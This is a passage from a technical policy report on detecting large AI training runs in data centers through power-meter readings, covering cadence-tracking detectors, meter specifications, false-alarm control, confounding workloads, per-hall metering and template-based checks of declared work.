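| 0.88 Hz | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0.0 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.00 Hz | −0.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

A path could reach the cell at 0.94 Hz in frame 3 from 0.88 Hz with a score of 5.0 − 1 = 4.0, from 0.94 Hz with 1.6, or from 1.00 Hz with 0.0 − 1 = −1.0. The program keeps the highest score, 4.0, adds the cell's contrast of 2.5, and stores 6.5.

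The highest total in the last frame is 7.8, so V = 7.8 / 4 = 1.95. The path with this total is 0.88, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.00 Hz. Its contrast values sum to 9.8, and the penalty for its two moves is 2.

A path restricted to one frequency would score much lower, at most 4.5 (at 0.88 Hz), or 1.13 per frame. The order of the peaks also matters. If the same four peaks alternated between 0.88 and 1.00 Hz, the best path would score only 1.25, because it would either incur penalties for large jumps or miss some of the peaks. Irregular activity produces such jumps, which can span up to 22 bins in the full band.

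With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. Keeping only the best total for each cell reduces the work to about 18,500 comparisons, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly.

### Why a test for one fixed frequency fails

Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with two standard tests. One of them, the spectral matched filter, averages the spectra of overlapping 51-second stretches and compares the tallest peak in the search band with the median. Its bins are about 0.02 Hz wide, so a steady wave concentrates its energy in a few of them and produces a tall peak. With no drift, this test detected 98% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

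Drift in the cadence spreads the energy over more frequency bins and lowers the peak. If the cadence drifts by 0.1 Hz in either direction, it crosses about ten bins. When Kimpson and colleagues gave the cadence a drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz, the filter's detection rate fell to 59%, and at 0.4 Hz it fell to 23%. For a run at 1 Hz, a drift of 0.1 Hz is a 10% change in speed, which is smaller than some slowdowns that researchers have measured in real clusters.

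The other test, the multitaper F-test, checks for a wave with exactly regular timing throughout the record. Even without drift, it detected at most 3% of runs, because step length varies randomly and each early or late step shifts all the steps that follow.

### What the tracker detected in simulation

The path tracker detected all 200 simulated training runs at each drift up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The largest drift is an extreme test because its standard deviation is at least as large as any cadence in the model. Removing the eight smaller jobs from the records changed these rates by at most two percentage points.

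The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. For each comparison, Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that at most two of 200 inference records exceeded it. With so few records, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

They also estimated how well an ideal method could do by building a benchmark test from the average spectra of thousands of simulated training and inference records, which a verifier at a real site would not have. The benchmark detected every run at every drift, so the records contained enough information to detect the few runs the tracker missed. The perfect result also shows that training and inference are easy to tell apart in the model, so the detection rates depend heavily on whether real data centers behave like the model.

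### The slowest meter that still works

These results assume a meter that takes 20 readings a second without averaging them. Kimpson and colleagues then made the simulated meter worse until detection failed. A meter has to satisfy three conditions at once:

- **It takes at least two readings a second.** Detection stayed near 100% at two readings a second, fell to 33% at one, and was no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.
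- **It averages each reading over no more than half a second.** Averaging over half a second left detection at 94%. Averaging over a full second lowered it to 32%, even at 20 readings a second.
- **No equipment between the chips and the meter removes most of the swing near the cadence.** Deep filtering at 1.0–1.2 Hz roughly halved detection, as noted earlier, but the same filtering centred on 0.8 Hz left it at 80–86%.

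At two readings a second, the tracker finds cadences above 1 Hz only at their false, lower frequencies, and only because the simulated meter had no anti-alias filter, which would remove fast changes before the meter takes its readings. With a sharp filter, a meter at this rate would lose every cadence above 1 Hz, which is half of the expected range. It would need about 3.4 readings a second to keep the whole search band.

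A verifier may still want the filter, because unrelated fast oscillations, such as the 14.7 Hz one from backup power equipment described earlier, can also appear at false frequencies. A meter that took ten readings a second would show that oscillation at 4.7 Hz, outside the search band, even without a filter. It would produce only 864,000 readings a day.

The meter doesn't need to be very accurate. The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5% of the average reading, and in the search band the power fluctuations from inference were about ten thousand times as strong as this noise. A constant calibration error would not matter either, because it would scale a peak and its background equally. Kimpson and colleagues did not model rounding, which could hide a small swing in power if a meter reported a large site's readings in coarse steps.

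Much of the necessary hardware already exists. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, commercial electricity meters sample voltage and current thousands of times a second, although they usually store only 15-minute totals. Many of the relays that protect local power lines can report up to 60 measurements a second. Sending ten readings a second from one power channel takes only a few kilobits a second, so the obstacles are mostly settings and communications.

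The 0.40 Hz pattern that Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe at a Virginia data center is within the tracker's search band, so the tracker might have flagged it. Nobody appears to have published a test of the tracker on that record.

### From five-minute windows to a verdict on a run

A large training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can examine many five-minute windows. A day contains 288 of them, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site that did only permitted work would trigger about three false alarms a day. If the windows were independent, 94% of days would have at least one. The verifier therefore needs a rule for combining windows.

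The simplest rule is for a verifier to count alarms and investigate any site that reaches ten in a day. Under the same assumptions, false alarms alone would reach ten on fewer than one day in a thousand. Kimpson and colleagues tested a counting rule of this kind, but it flagged fewer runs than their main method. It also requires the verifier to decide in advance how long to observe.

Their main method lets the verifier stop at any time:

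1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. If n of those are at least as high, p = (1 + n) / 5,001.
2. Convert p into a measure of evidence, e = 1 / (2√p).
3. Multiply together the values of e from all the windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

An unremarkable window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five such windows in a row would raise the alarm after 25 minutes. The strongest possible window, which scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows, multiplies the product by about 35, so two in a row would raise the alarm.

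On permitted work, e averages 1 over all windows. If the windows are also independent, then by Ville's inequality the product has at most a 0.1% chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the method raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with that limit given the small number of events.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who disguised their training. The runs that were hardest to detect went undetected in 13% of cases after a day. In a small test, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more compute.

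In these simulated days, the run was already under way when the test began. A real verifier would not know when a run started, and the method takes longer to detect a run that starts after the test has been going for a long time. Although e averages 1, a few high values account for much of that average, so a typical permitted window shrinks the product by nearly a fifth. After a month of permitted work, the product would be so small that even an unbroken series of the strongest possible windows would take about 39 hours to raise it above 1,000.

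Restarting each day would solve this, but the one-in-a-thousand limit would then apply to each day separately. One site could have a false alarm about every three years, and a network of 100 sites could have one about every ten days. Inspectors could probably handle that many, especially if a first alarm only led to questions for the operator.

### How realistic is the simulated training?

The training records come from Ko and Zhu's model, to which Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift. They could not replace the model with measurements from a single chip, because a single chip never has to wait for others. On one fully loaded A100 drawing about 370 W, the training cycle changed the power draw by only a few watts, or 0.4%, compared with a 30% dip in the model.

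Logs from a real job support part of the model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* analyses one of the Llama-2 fine-tuning jobs that Vercellino and colleagues recorded, on 16 H100s. The chips' power rose and fell almost exactly together, and the swing was about 22% of their total power. Most step lengths varied by 3–4%, compared with 10% in the model, so real step timing may be steadier than simulated. But this was a small job that used the servers' main memory to save space on the GPUs, so its timing may not be typical of large runs.

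The logs also show that the tracker's search band excludes some step cadences. Each step of that job lasted about ten seconds, a cadence of 0.1 Hz, and steps in two other logged jobs lasted about 13 and 16 seconds. These cadences are all well below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz, as is the cadence of the six-second step calculated earlier for a large batch. The tracker might still detect faster waves at multiples of these cadences, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

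A verifier could extend the band to lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.3 Hz, a 16-second frame holds about five cycles. Holding five cycles of a 16-second step would require an 80-second frame, and a five-minute record would then contain only six overlapping frames instead of 36. An hour-long record would contain 89, so the verifier could search for slow cadences in longer records, though the first result would come later.

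### How realistic is the simulated inference?

The inference model has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues wrote it themselves and have not checked it against measured power. It contains no regular cycle, so the tracker can detect little besides chance fluctuations and the weak cycles of the smaller jobs. If real inference has a regular cycle, the true false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1%.

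Measurements support the irregular pattern in some conditions. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) found that a server's power closely follows the number of requests it is handling. Power jumps when new prompts arrive, stays high while the server generates answers, and falls as requests finish. If users send requests at random times, these changes should have no fixed frequency.

But *LLM-PowerTrace* describes a regular power pattern when a server always handles a fixed number of requests. The requests in each group start together and finish at similar times, and then the next group starts, so each power cycle lasts about as long as the server takes to answer a request. If the answers are short, the cycle's frequency could fall inside the search band. Jain and colleagues measured a language model that spent about one second processing prompts and two seconds generating answers, a cycle that would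 repeat at about 0.33 Hz.

Servers in a large building would probably finish their groups at different times, which would weaken the cycle in their combined power draw. A job that synchronized many servers could still resemble training, as could other periodic work.

*LLM-PowerTrace* found that the pattern of arriving requests affected the shape of the power record more than any other factor it tested. Sparse or bursty traffic made the fastest changes in power about twenty times as steep. A single set of values for the inference model therefore can't represent every site, or even one site throughout the day.

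The simulation deliberately makes inference power fluctuate widely, by about 40% of its peak. With 1,000 independent servers, the fluctuation would be only about 1.3%, and a large training run would be easier to detect. But the small permitted jobs would also stand out more, because the tracker compares each bin with the median of its frame. A threshold that suits widely fluctuating inference might therefore produce more false alarms at a site where inference power is steadier.

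### Tests against real background power

The closest test on real recordings used a different detector. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* added the power logs of real training jobs to recordings from the electrical networks of the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The detector measured how much the power varied in a low-frequency band each hour and compared the result with the site's usual level.

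The detector found a 16-chip fine-tuning job in every hour when the job drew power from only one of the supply's three phases. It did so both at a building supply of about 250 kVA (1 kVA is close to 1 kW) and at a 1.2 MVA section of the campus network, where the job's power swing of about 2.4 kW was only 0.2% of the load. When the job drew power evenly from all three phases, the detector mostly failed to detect it.

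A run that occupies most of a data center would produce a far larger swing relative to the site's load, so the signal strength in these results is encouraging. The results do not show whether a detector could distinguish training from inference, because the background load came from ordinary campus equipment.

The false alarms are more worrying. A standard formula, which assumes that background fluctuations have the same spectrum every hour, predicted that about 0.1 out of 120 hours at the Berkeley site would have false alarms. The detector raised them in 37 to 110 of those hours, depending on its settings. Thresholds based on each site's earlier recordings worked better, but in three of 18 single-phase tests, false alarms were still 7 to 13 times as common as intended because the background had changed from one week to the next.

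Changes that last for hours would also undermine the method for combining windows, which assumes that false alarms are independent. If new cooling equipment made every permitted window at a site slightly unusual, with p = 0.1, no single window would count as an alarm at the 1% level. But each would multiply the product by 1.58, so the product would pass 1,000 after 80 minutes.

Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the site's own records of periods known to contain no training, or from artificial records derived from each new measurement. The first approach would require the verifier to confirm in some other way, such as an inspection, that no training was taking place, and to recalibrate when the equipment or the permitted work changed. Kimpson and colleagues also plan to record training on many GPUs with an outside meter, but do not yet have the hardware.

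## What happens to the reading when many kinds of work share a building?

In their simulated building, Kimpson and colleagues gave one large job 90% of the AI power. Real sites may be much more mixed. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the GPU time behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final training runs took 18% of it, and the rest went to trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings. A building meter at such a developer would record the combined power of many smaller jobs for much of the year.

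### How the loads add up

Suppose a building holds 100,000 accelerators. A training run uses 10,000 of them, and each one's power rises and falls by 200 W in step with the others. The remaining 90,000 do unrelated work. Their power also varies by about 200 W each, but at random times. Synchronised swings add in full, while independent ones follow the square-root rule described earlier:

- Training run: 10,000 × 200 W = 2 MW
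- Everything else: √90,000 × 200 W = 300 × 200 W = 60 kW

A tenth of the chips therefore produces a swing about 33 times as large as all the others combined. A synchronised group of about 320 chips would match the swing from the rest of the building. The run stands out even more in a frequency spectrum, because its swing is concentrated near one frequency while random variations spread over many.

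The 200 W figure is modest. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 falls from 700 W to about 100 W in each cycle. Including power-supply losses, the swing on the grid side is 667 W per GPU, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs.

The square-root rule needs the 90,000 chips to be truly independent. If each of M chips varies by s watts, the combined variation is

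S = s × √(M × [1 + (M − 1) × ρ])

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of chips. It is 0 for independent chips and 1 for chips in perfect step. With 90,000 chips, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the combined variation from 60 kW to 1.8 MW, nearly as much as the training run.

### When jobs do not vary independently

Inference is correlated because users keep similar hours, and particular events can add shared peaks, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes.

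*From Servers to Sites* simulated 240 inference servers over a day, using request records from Microsoft's cloud service. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the mean for one server and 12.7% for the whole site. If the servers had been fully independent, the site figure would have been about 4%. Most of the difference probably comes from the daily cycle that all the servers share. The simulation shifted each server's requests by a random amount of time, so real traffic could be more strongly correlated. AI agents may increase the correlation further, because one finished request can trigger several more.

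Shared demand of this kind mostly changes over minutes or hours. It can distort an estimate based on average power, but it adds little variation near 1 Hz, the frequency range the tracker uses to detect training. Correlation interferes with the tracker only if something makes many chips change their power draw together every second or so.

Job schedulers, the programs that assign work to chips, create a different kind of dependence between workloads. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) simulated a pool of GPUs that ran both inference and queued batch jobs. When users sent fewer requests, batch jobs filled the free chips. Total power was often smoother than with either kind of work alone, but it could also have larger ramps over short periods. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) looked for the same relationship between job mix and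 power variability in records from a real cluster, but the data were too uncertain to confirm it.

A full queue is therefore another reason, besides round-the-clock inference, why a flat load is weak evidence of a long training run.

### Permitted work with a cycle of its own

An agreement that bans only large training runs would probably allow fine-tuning and small training runs. These have cycles too, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker would detect them. In their simulation, each of the eight small jobs accounted for only about 1% of the site's peak AI power, so its cycle was faint. A bigger permitted job would have a more noticeable cycle.

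Fine-tuning could even look larger than it is. Power dips by 80% in Ko and Zhu's fine-tuning model. With dips that deep, a job that draws 100 MW while computing, and computes for 80% of each cycle, would produce a wave about 30 MW high. The 100 MW training job in the earlier example produced a 16 MW wave, which a fine-tuning job of about 55 MW would match.

Other work repeats as well:

| Work | Time for one cycle | Frequency (Hz) | Basis |
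|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in Ko and Zhu's model | 1.4–3.3 s | 0.3–0.7 | Model |
| Training, in recordings studied by Xie and colleagues | 10–13 s | 0.08–0.1 | Measured GPU power |
| Inference, in the same study | 0.75 s | 1.3 | Measured GPU power |
| Text generation on one AMD accelerator | About 3 s | 0.3 | Measured GPU power |
| Bulk inference, one batch after another | 10–85 s | 0.01–0.1 | Measured length of single batches |
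| LSMS, a physics program | Tens of seconds | Below 0.1 | Measured GPU power |
| Power controller of an A100 | 2.2–3.2 s | 0.31–0.45 | Measured GPU power |

In *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated frequency spectra for five recordings from a public dataset. The inference cycle fell inside the tracker's search band of 0.3–1.7 Hz, while the training steps were too slow for it. The training recordings also had peaks at multiples of the step frequency, some of which could fall inside the band. Xie and colleagues warn that the five recordings may not represent AI work in general. Even so, the inference result weakens the assumption, built into the simulated building, that inference has no regular cycle.

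Bulk inference processes many prompts with no user waiting, for example to test a model or produce training data. When Vercellino and colleagues gave a server a fixed batch of prompts, power rose quickly, then held steady or declined until the batch finished. Each batch took about 10 to 85 seconds, so a server given one batch after another would repeat this power pattern at that interval. The cycle would resemble the slow training steps in the table more than a once-a-second pattern.

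Some operators also process prompts on a separate pool of servers. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from such a pool, but they expect that it could develop a training-like cycle under steady load, because it repeats the same large calculation and then transfers the results.

Power use can swing even more in scientific programs than in training. Jain and colleagues recorded the program LSMS on an AMD MI300X, a data-center accelerator. Only one step, the inversion of large matrices, runs on the GPU, so the GPU's power briefly jumps above its rated maximum, then stays near its idle level of about 170 W while the CPU does the rest. Repeated short bursts also add faster waves to the power signal. If a two-second burst came every 20 seconds, the wave at 0.3 Hz would be half as high as the main one at 0.05 Hz. Nobody appears to have tested whether the tracker mistakes such a program for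 training.

### A cycle from the chip's own controller

Some cycles in a power reading come from the hardware rather than the job. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a peak at 0.31–0.45 Hz that came from the card's power-management circuit. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load.

The peak should matter less in a large building. The controllers on separate cards run independently, so by the square-root rule their combined wave should be small compared with that of a synchronised training run. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, and it would fail if, for example, a shared power limit made the controllers act together.

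Kimpson and colleagues also tested whether a more elaborate method could distinguish training from loads that look like it. They calculated eight properties of each simulated power record, such as the strength of its regular cycle and how closely one cycle resembled the next. Three classifiers, two using these properties and one using the shape of the power curve, separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. But when tested on five other loads that were not training, including a controller cycle, a repetitive non-AI program and inference whose requests arrived in regular waves, each classifier misclassified at least 97% of the records from each load as training.

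Better classifiers may reject some of these, but not all. In one of the five loads, the chips carried out complete training steps and then discarded the results. This drew the same power as training, so no power meter, however fast, could tell the two apart. A regular cycle shows that a site is running work with a training-like schedule, but the verifier has to find out separately what the work is.

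### Reinforcement learning

Conversely, training can lack its usual cycle. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 84% for a model trained on code and 91% for one trained on mathematics.

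Morrison and colleagues measured GPU power during a stage of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model's development in which some GPUs generated answers and others trained on them. The generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 W each, close to the 620–649 W of ordinary pre-training. The training GPUs averaged only 130–220 W because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers. Generation used 87% of the stage's energy.

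A run of 10,000 GPUs divided the same way would have about 7,100 generating answers and 2,900 training. The generating GPUs would draw 4.3 MW and the training GPUs about 0.6 MW on average. If a waiting GPU draws 100 W, the training GPUs would have to draw about 550 W each when busy to reach their average. If they all started and stopped together, their combined power would swing by 1.3 MW.

That swing would be much slower than a normal training step. Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. If we assume a speed of 50 tokens a second, the longest would take 11 minutes. The usual once-a-second rhythm might appear only in bursts, while the trainers processed a batch.

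What a building meter records would also depend on how the developer arranges the GPUs. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, a study from Nvidia, ran three arrangements:

- **The same GPUs take turns generating and training.** The whole group changes phase together, so its total power should show a slow, regular pattern.
- **Separate groups generate and train, each waiting for the other.** One group's power rises as the other's falls, so the changes partly cancel at a building meter. A meter on each group would still record them.
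- **Separate groups work at the same time.** Trainers use answers from slightly older versions of the model, so neither group has to wait as often. The total is likely to be steadier, and most of it would look like inference.

Even within the generating phase, power may decline gradually, because GPUs that finish their answers early sit idle until the longest answer is done. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase.

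Sharma and colleagues published only the average GPU power in each phase on 32 H100s, but a search for a cadence would need a second-by-second record. No published recording from a building meter appears to cover reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how often the tracker would detect it. This gap matters because reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU time spent on Olmo 3, and Morrison and colleagues expect its share to grow. An agreement would also need to state whether the answers generated during reinforcement learning count towards a limit on training.

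### Training in loosely connected groups

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips each train a full copy of the model. Each group takes many training steps alone, then exchanges its accumulated changes with the others. Because the exchanges are rare, the groups can be in different buildings or cities.

Each group still has its own cadence, but the groups are not synchronized. If 10,000 chips in one building formed ten groups of 1,000, and each chip's power swung by 200 W, each group would swing by 0.2 MW. Their combined swing would be about 0.6 MW, instead of the 2 MW they would produce if synchronized, and it would be spread over ten slightly different frequencies. With 625 groups of 16 chips, the combined swing would be only 80 kW, close to the random variation of the other 90,000 chips in the first example.

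If the groups all paused together to exchange their changes, the pause could be easier to detect in the power readings than the steps. With one-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, the whole run's power would dip about every eight minutes.

If the groups are spread over many sites, a power reading at one site could reveal a small training job, but not that it was part of a larger run. A group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW including cooling, according to *Detection of dark compute*. The power draw of the 16-chip fine-tuning job described earlier swung by about 2.4 kW, which would be 9% of that load and easy to detect on a meter that served nothing else. To show that hundreds of these jobs belonged to one large run, a verifier might look for pauses at the same moments, though records of network traffic would probably be stronger evidence.

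There appears to be no published power recording of a run spread over several sites. The closest test is Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of one asynchronous run whose cadence drifted and slipped. Their three classifiers flagged 47%, 59% and 100% of its records. These results were far less consistent than those for synchronised training.

### Why a cycle does not reveal the size of a run

The size of a power swing is the number of chips multiplied by the swing per chip, and the verifier usually knows neither. A 2 MW swing could come from 10,000 chips that each vary by 200 W or 3,000 that each vary by 667 W. A training run that exchanges gradients while it computes has shallower dips, so a large, efficient run could produce a smaller swing than a small, badly organised one.

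Two runs can also combine. Krajacic and colleagues studied two data centers on the same grid, and the same arithmetic applies to two jobs behind one meter. If their waves have heights A₁ and A₂ and the same frequency, the combined height is

√(A₁² + A₂² + 2 × A₁ × A₂ × cos φ)

where φ is the difference in their timing, expressed as an angle. Waves of 10 and 6 MW add to 16 MW if they peak together, but leave only 4 MW if one peaks while the other is at its lowest. If the cadences are slightly different, say 0.90 and 0.91 Hz, the total moves between these extremes every 100 seconds. A steady five-minute record could separate the two frequencies. The tracker's 16-second frames could not.

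Even a correct count of the chips would not give the number of operations, which also depends on how fast the chips ran and for how long.

### Why total energy cannot divide the work

An energy meter adds up all the jobs:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E(shared)

One reading cannot determine all the terms on the right. The 100 MW site in the earlier example performed about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That total could be one run far above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or 18 separate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

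Power that jobs share is also hard to attribute. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* estimates that GPUs assigned to jobs accounted for 67% of one cluster's IT power, idle GPUs for under 2%, and the rest of the servers for 31%. There is no single correct way to divide that 31% among jobs. For example, if the cluster ran only two jobs with equal numbers of GPUs, one might draw 600 W per GPU and the other 300 W. The first job would be responsible for about 66% of the cluster's IT power if the 31% were divided by GPU power, or about 60% if it were divided by number of GPUs.

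Energy use is also an imperfect measure of how much work each job did. In one test, Sharma and colleagues lowered the GPUs' clock speeds, which cut the energy per training token by 28% but slowed training by only 0.4%. Two jobs could therefore process the same number of tokens at almost the same speed but use different amounts of energy.

A verifier might get a better estimate of a job's power by watching the job end. If a 0.9 Hz cycle disappeared and the building's power fell by 40 MW at the same moment, the job probably used about 40 MW. This works only if nothing replaces the job. In the 10 MW training site that Vercellino and colleagues simulated, no jobs queued when 20% of the servers were busy on average, but at 80%, three-quarters of jobs queued, for an average of 6.5 hours. At a site that busy, the scheduler would quickly assign new work to the free chips, and the power used by that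 work would hide most of the drop.

### Separate meters for halls and rows

The most direct remedy is to put fewer jobs behind each meter. Suppose the 100,000 chips in the first example are split equally among ten halls, and the training run fills one of them. That hall's meter records the full 2 MW swing with no other jobs in the background, while the other halls each vary by about 20 kW. The training hall's energy reading also sets an upper limit on the energy the run could have used, which the building's total could not do.

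The benefit is smaller if the run is spread evenly across the ten halls. Each hall would then have 1,000 synchronised chips, with a swing of 0.2 MW, and 9,000 independent ones that vary by 19 kW. That ratio is about 10 to 1, compared with 33 to 1 at the building's meter. The verifier can recover the 33 to 1 ratio by adding the readings from all the halls, provided the meters' clocks are synchronised. Matching cycles in several halls would also suggest they were running the same job.

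Meters at several levels can also reveal unmetered branches. The hall readings should add up to the reading on the main feed, apart from small losses, so a larger difference suggests a load that no hall meter covers. *Detection of dark compute* tested this comparison with data from the Caltech campus. Two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. With the ordinary load subtracted, the remaining noise was 3.6–5.3 kW, so the start of a 26 kW load stood out even during the day. Electricity companies already use the method against theft. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate illegal connections, many of them at cannabis farms, and reduced theft by more than 80%.

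Many sites already meter their racks, but often too slowly to show a training cadence. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), for example, uses records from a computing centre that logs the power of 74 rack-level distribution units every 30 seconds. Such readings can still help divide energy among racks.

Separate meters work best if the operator keeps different kinds of work in different rows. A training-like cycle in an inference row would then give a verifier reason to ask questions. The operator would lose some flexibility, because batch jobs could no longer fill idle chips in those rows. Row meters would also reveal more about the operator's business than one meter on the main feed would.

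### Declared schedules and lists of known cycles

An operator could also declare its jobs in advance. It might give each job's start time, expected duration, number and location of chips, and approximate step length. If the schedule listed a fine-tuning job with two-second steps in hall 4, a 0.5 Hz cycle would need investigation in hall 7 but not in hall 4.

No published study appears to have tested such schedules. They would need generous margins, since queues can delay a job by hours and a slow component can lengthen its steps by tens of per cent. Inference would be the hardest to schedule because users decide when to send requests. Even if a cycle appeared at the expected time and frequency, a job other than the declared one could have produced it, so the verifier would still need a way to check the work itself.

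Kimpson and colleagues suggest a list of known harmless cycles for each site. Gravitational-wave physicists keep similar lists of interference from their own instruments and discard any candidate signal that matches. The verifier would need access to a data center's hardware to find out which cycles it produces. The A100's controller would take up a tenth of the tracker's search band. In Ko and Zhu's model, that would not affect training runs, whose cadences start at 0.5 Hz, but would cover about a third of the range for fine-tuning.

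The tracker ignores every listed frequency, so it would also miss a training run with the same cadence. Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knows the list could exploit this. A verifier with meters in several halls would not have to ignore a listed frequency completely, because independent controllers in different halls would drift out of step, while a synchronised run across those halls would stay in step.

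## Can a verifier check that only declared work is running?

A verifier could check that a chip is running only declared work without having to recognise training. It would record the chip's power or current during declared work, then flag any later reading that differs too much from that recording. Undeclared training should stand out because the recording does not contain it. Detecting it with a classifier that learns from labelled examples is harder, because the operator's training may look unlike any of those examples.

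### Signatures of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart, who proposed making these recordings during temporary access to the operator's code, give two reasons to expect better results than from a classifier built elsewhere. First, the readings come from the operator's own chips and software, so the verifier does not have to predict their behaviour from tests on other machines. Second, hidden training would have to match one particular permitted job, such as a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters answering questions on 128 H100s, which is a much narrower target than looking unlike training.

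The operator would also reveal less than if inspectors could always read its code. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's power draw to depend little on the subject of the questions it answers. An inspector could therefore record the power draw while watching a model answer questions about sport, then use the recording to monitor the same model when it handles national security questions. The inspectors would still see sensitive code, so they might have to live on site for a time and have only restricted contact with their home country.

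### Templates for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. An inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead works. Yan and Glaser compare two solutions in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. The attribute approach checks general properties, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. The template approach compares the object's radiation with a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

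A classifier for training resembles the attribute approach because it relies on properties that training runs share, and a reference recording is a kind of template. According to Yan and Glaser, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of identical items. A data center where thousands of chips run the same service would fit that description.

A template can be simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sandia National Laboratories system that identifies warhead components from 16 numbers, each a measure of gamma radiation in one energy range. The system's predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium components in their containers at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, since 1994.

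A template is useful only if the reference object is authentic, and Yan and Glaser call proving authenticity the most fundamental challenge. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors pick a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is probably real, because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on its deployed warheads being real. A surprise visit to a data center would give less assurance, because the operator can change what a chip is doing within seconds.

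It is also uncertain whether two different objects could produce the same signature. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, treat this as an open question for warheads. For computer chips, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) reports mixed results from using power recordings to detect hidden malicious functions. The study fitted a model to 1,600 recordings of normal operation and used another 400 to set the detection threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model easily detected some of the functions and caught a subtler one 53% of the time. It did no better than chance on one whose recordings looked the same as normal ones.

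### Kimpson's experiment

Kimpson tested the idea on AI work in November 2026 and found no earlier test that used an outside sensor. The experiment used the H200 card, current probe and small language model described earlier. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Other runs contained training or non-AI programs.

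The reference had two parts, neither of which included training. Kimpson fitted a model of normal behaviour to about 57 minutes of declared work, then set the alarm threshold using another 28 minutes of text generation and idling, recorded on a later day. He cut all recordings into five-second windows and described each window by 25 properties of the current, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

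The model is an isolation forest, a program that measures how easily it can separate one item from the rest. It works as follows:

1. It draws 256 windows at random from the first part of the reference.
2. It picks one of the 25 properties at random, and a random value between the lowest and highest that these windows have for it. It then splits the windows into those above the value and those below.
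3. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every window is alone or the program reaches a set limit. The resulting sequence of splits is called a tree.
4. It builds 500 such trees, each from a new random draw.
5. It sends a new window through every tree and counts the splits that the window passes before it reaches the end of a branch.

A window that resembles much of the declared work lands in a crowded part of the tree, where the program needs many splits to separate neighbours. An unusual window lands in a sparse part and reaches the end after only a few. The program converts the count into a score:

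score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits a window passes over all 500 trees, including an estimate for groups that the program left undivided. The constant c is the average expected for a tree built from 256 windows, about 10.2. A window that passes ten splits on average scores about 0.5, and one that passes five scores about 0.71, so a higher score means a more unusual window.

To set the threshold, Kimpson scored the 340 windows in the second part of the reference and chose the value that only 5% of them exceeded. That value was 0.629, which corresponds to just under seven splits. The threshold needs separate recordings because the program was trained on the windows in the first part and would tend to score them as too normal.

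For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window started every second. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, and ended after five consecutive windows stayed at or below it.

### How well the check worked

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows from a separate test day.

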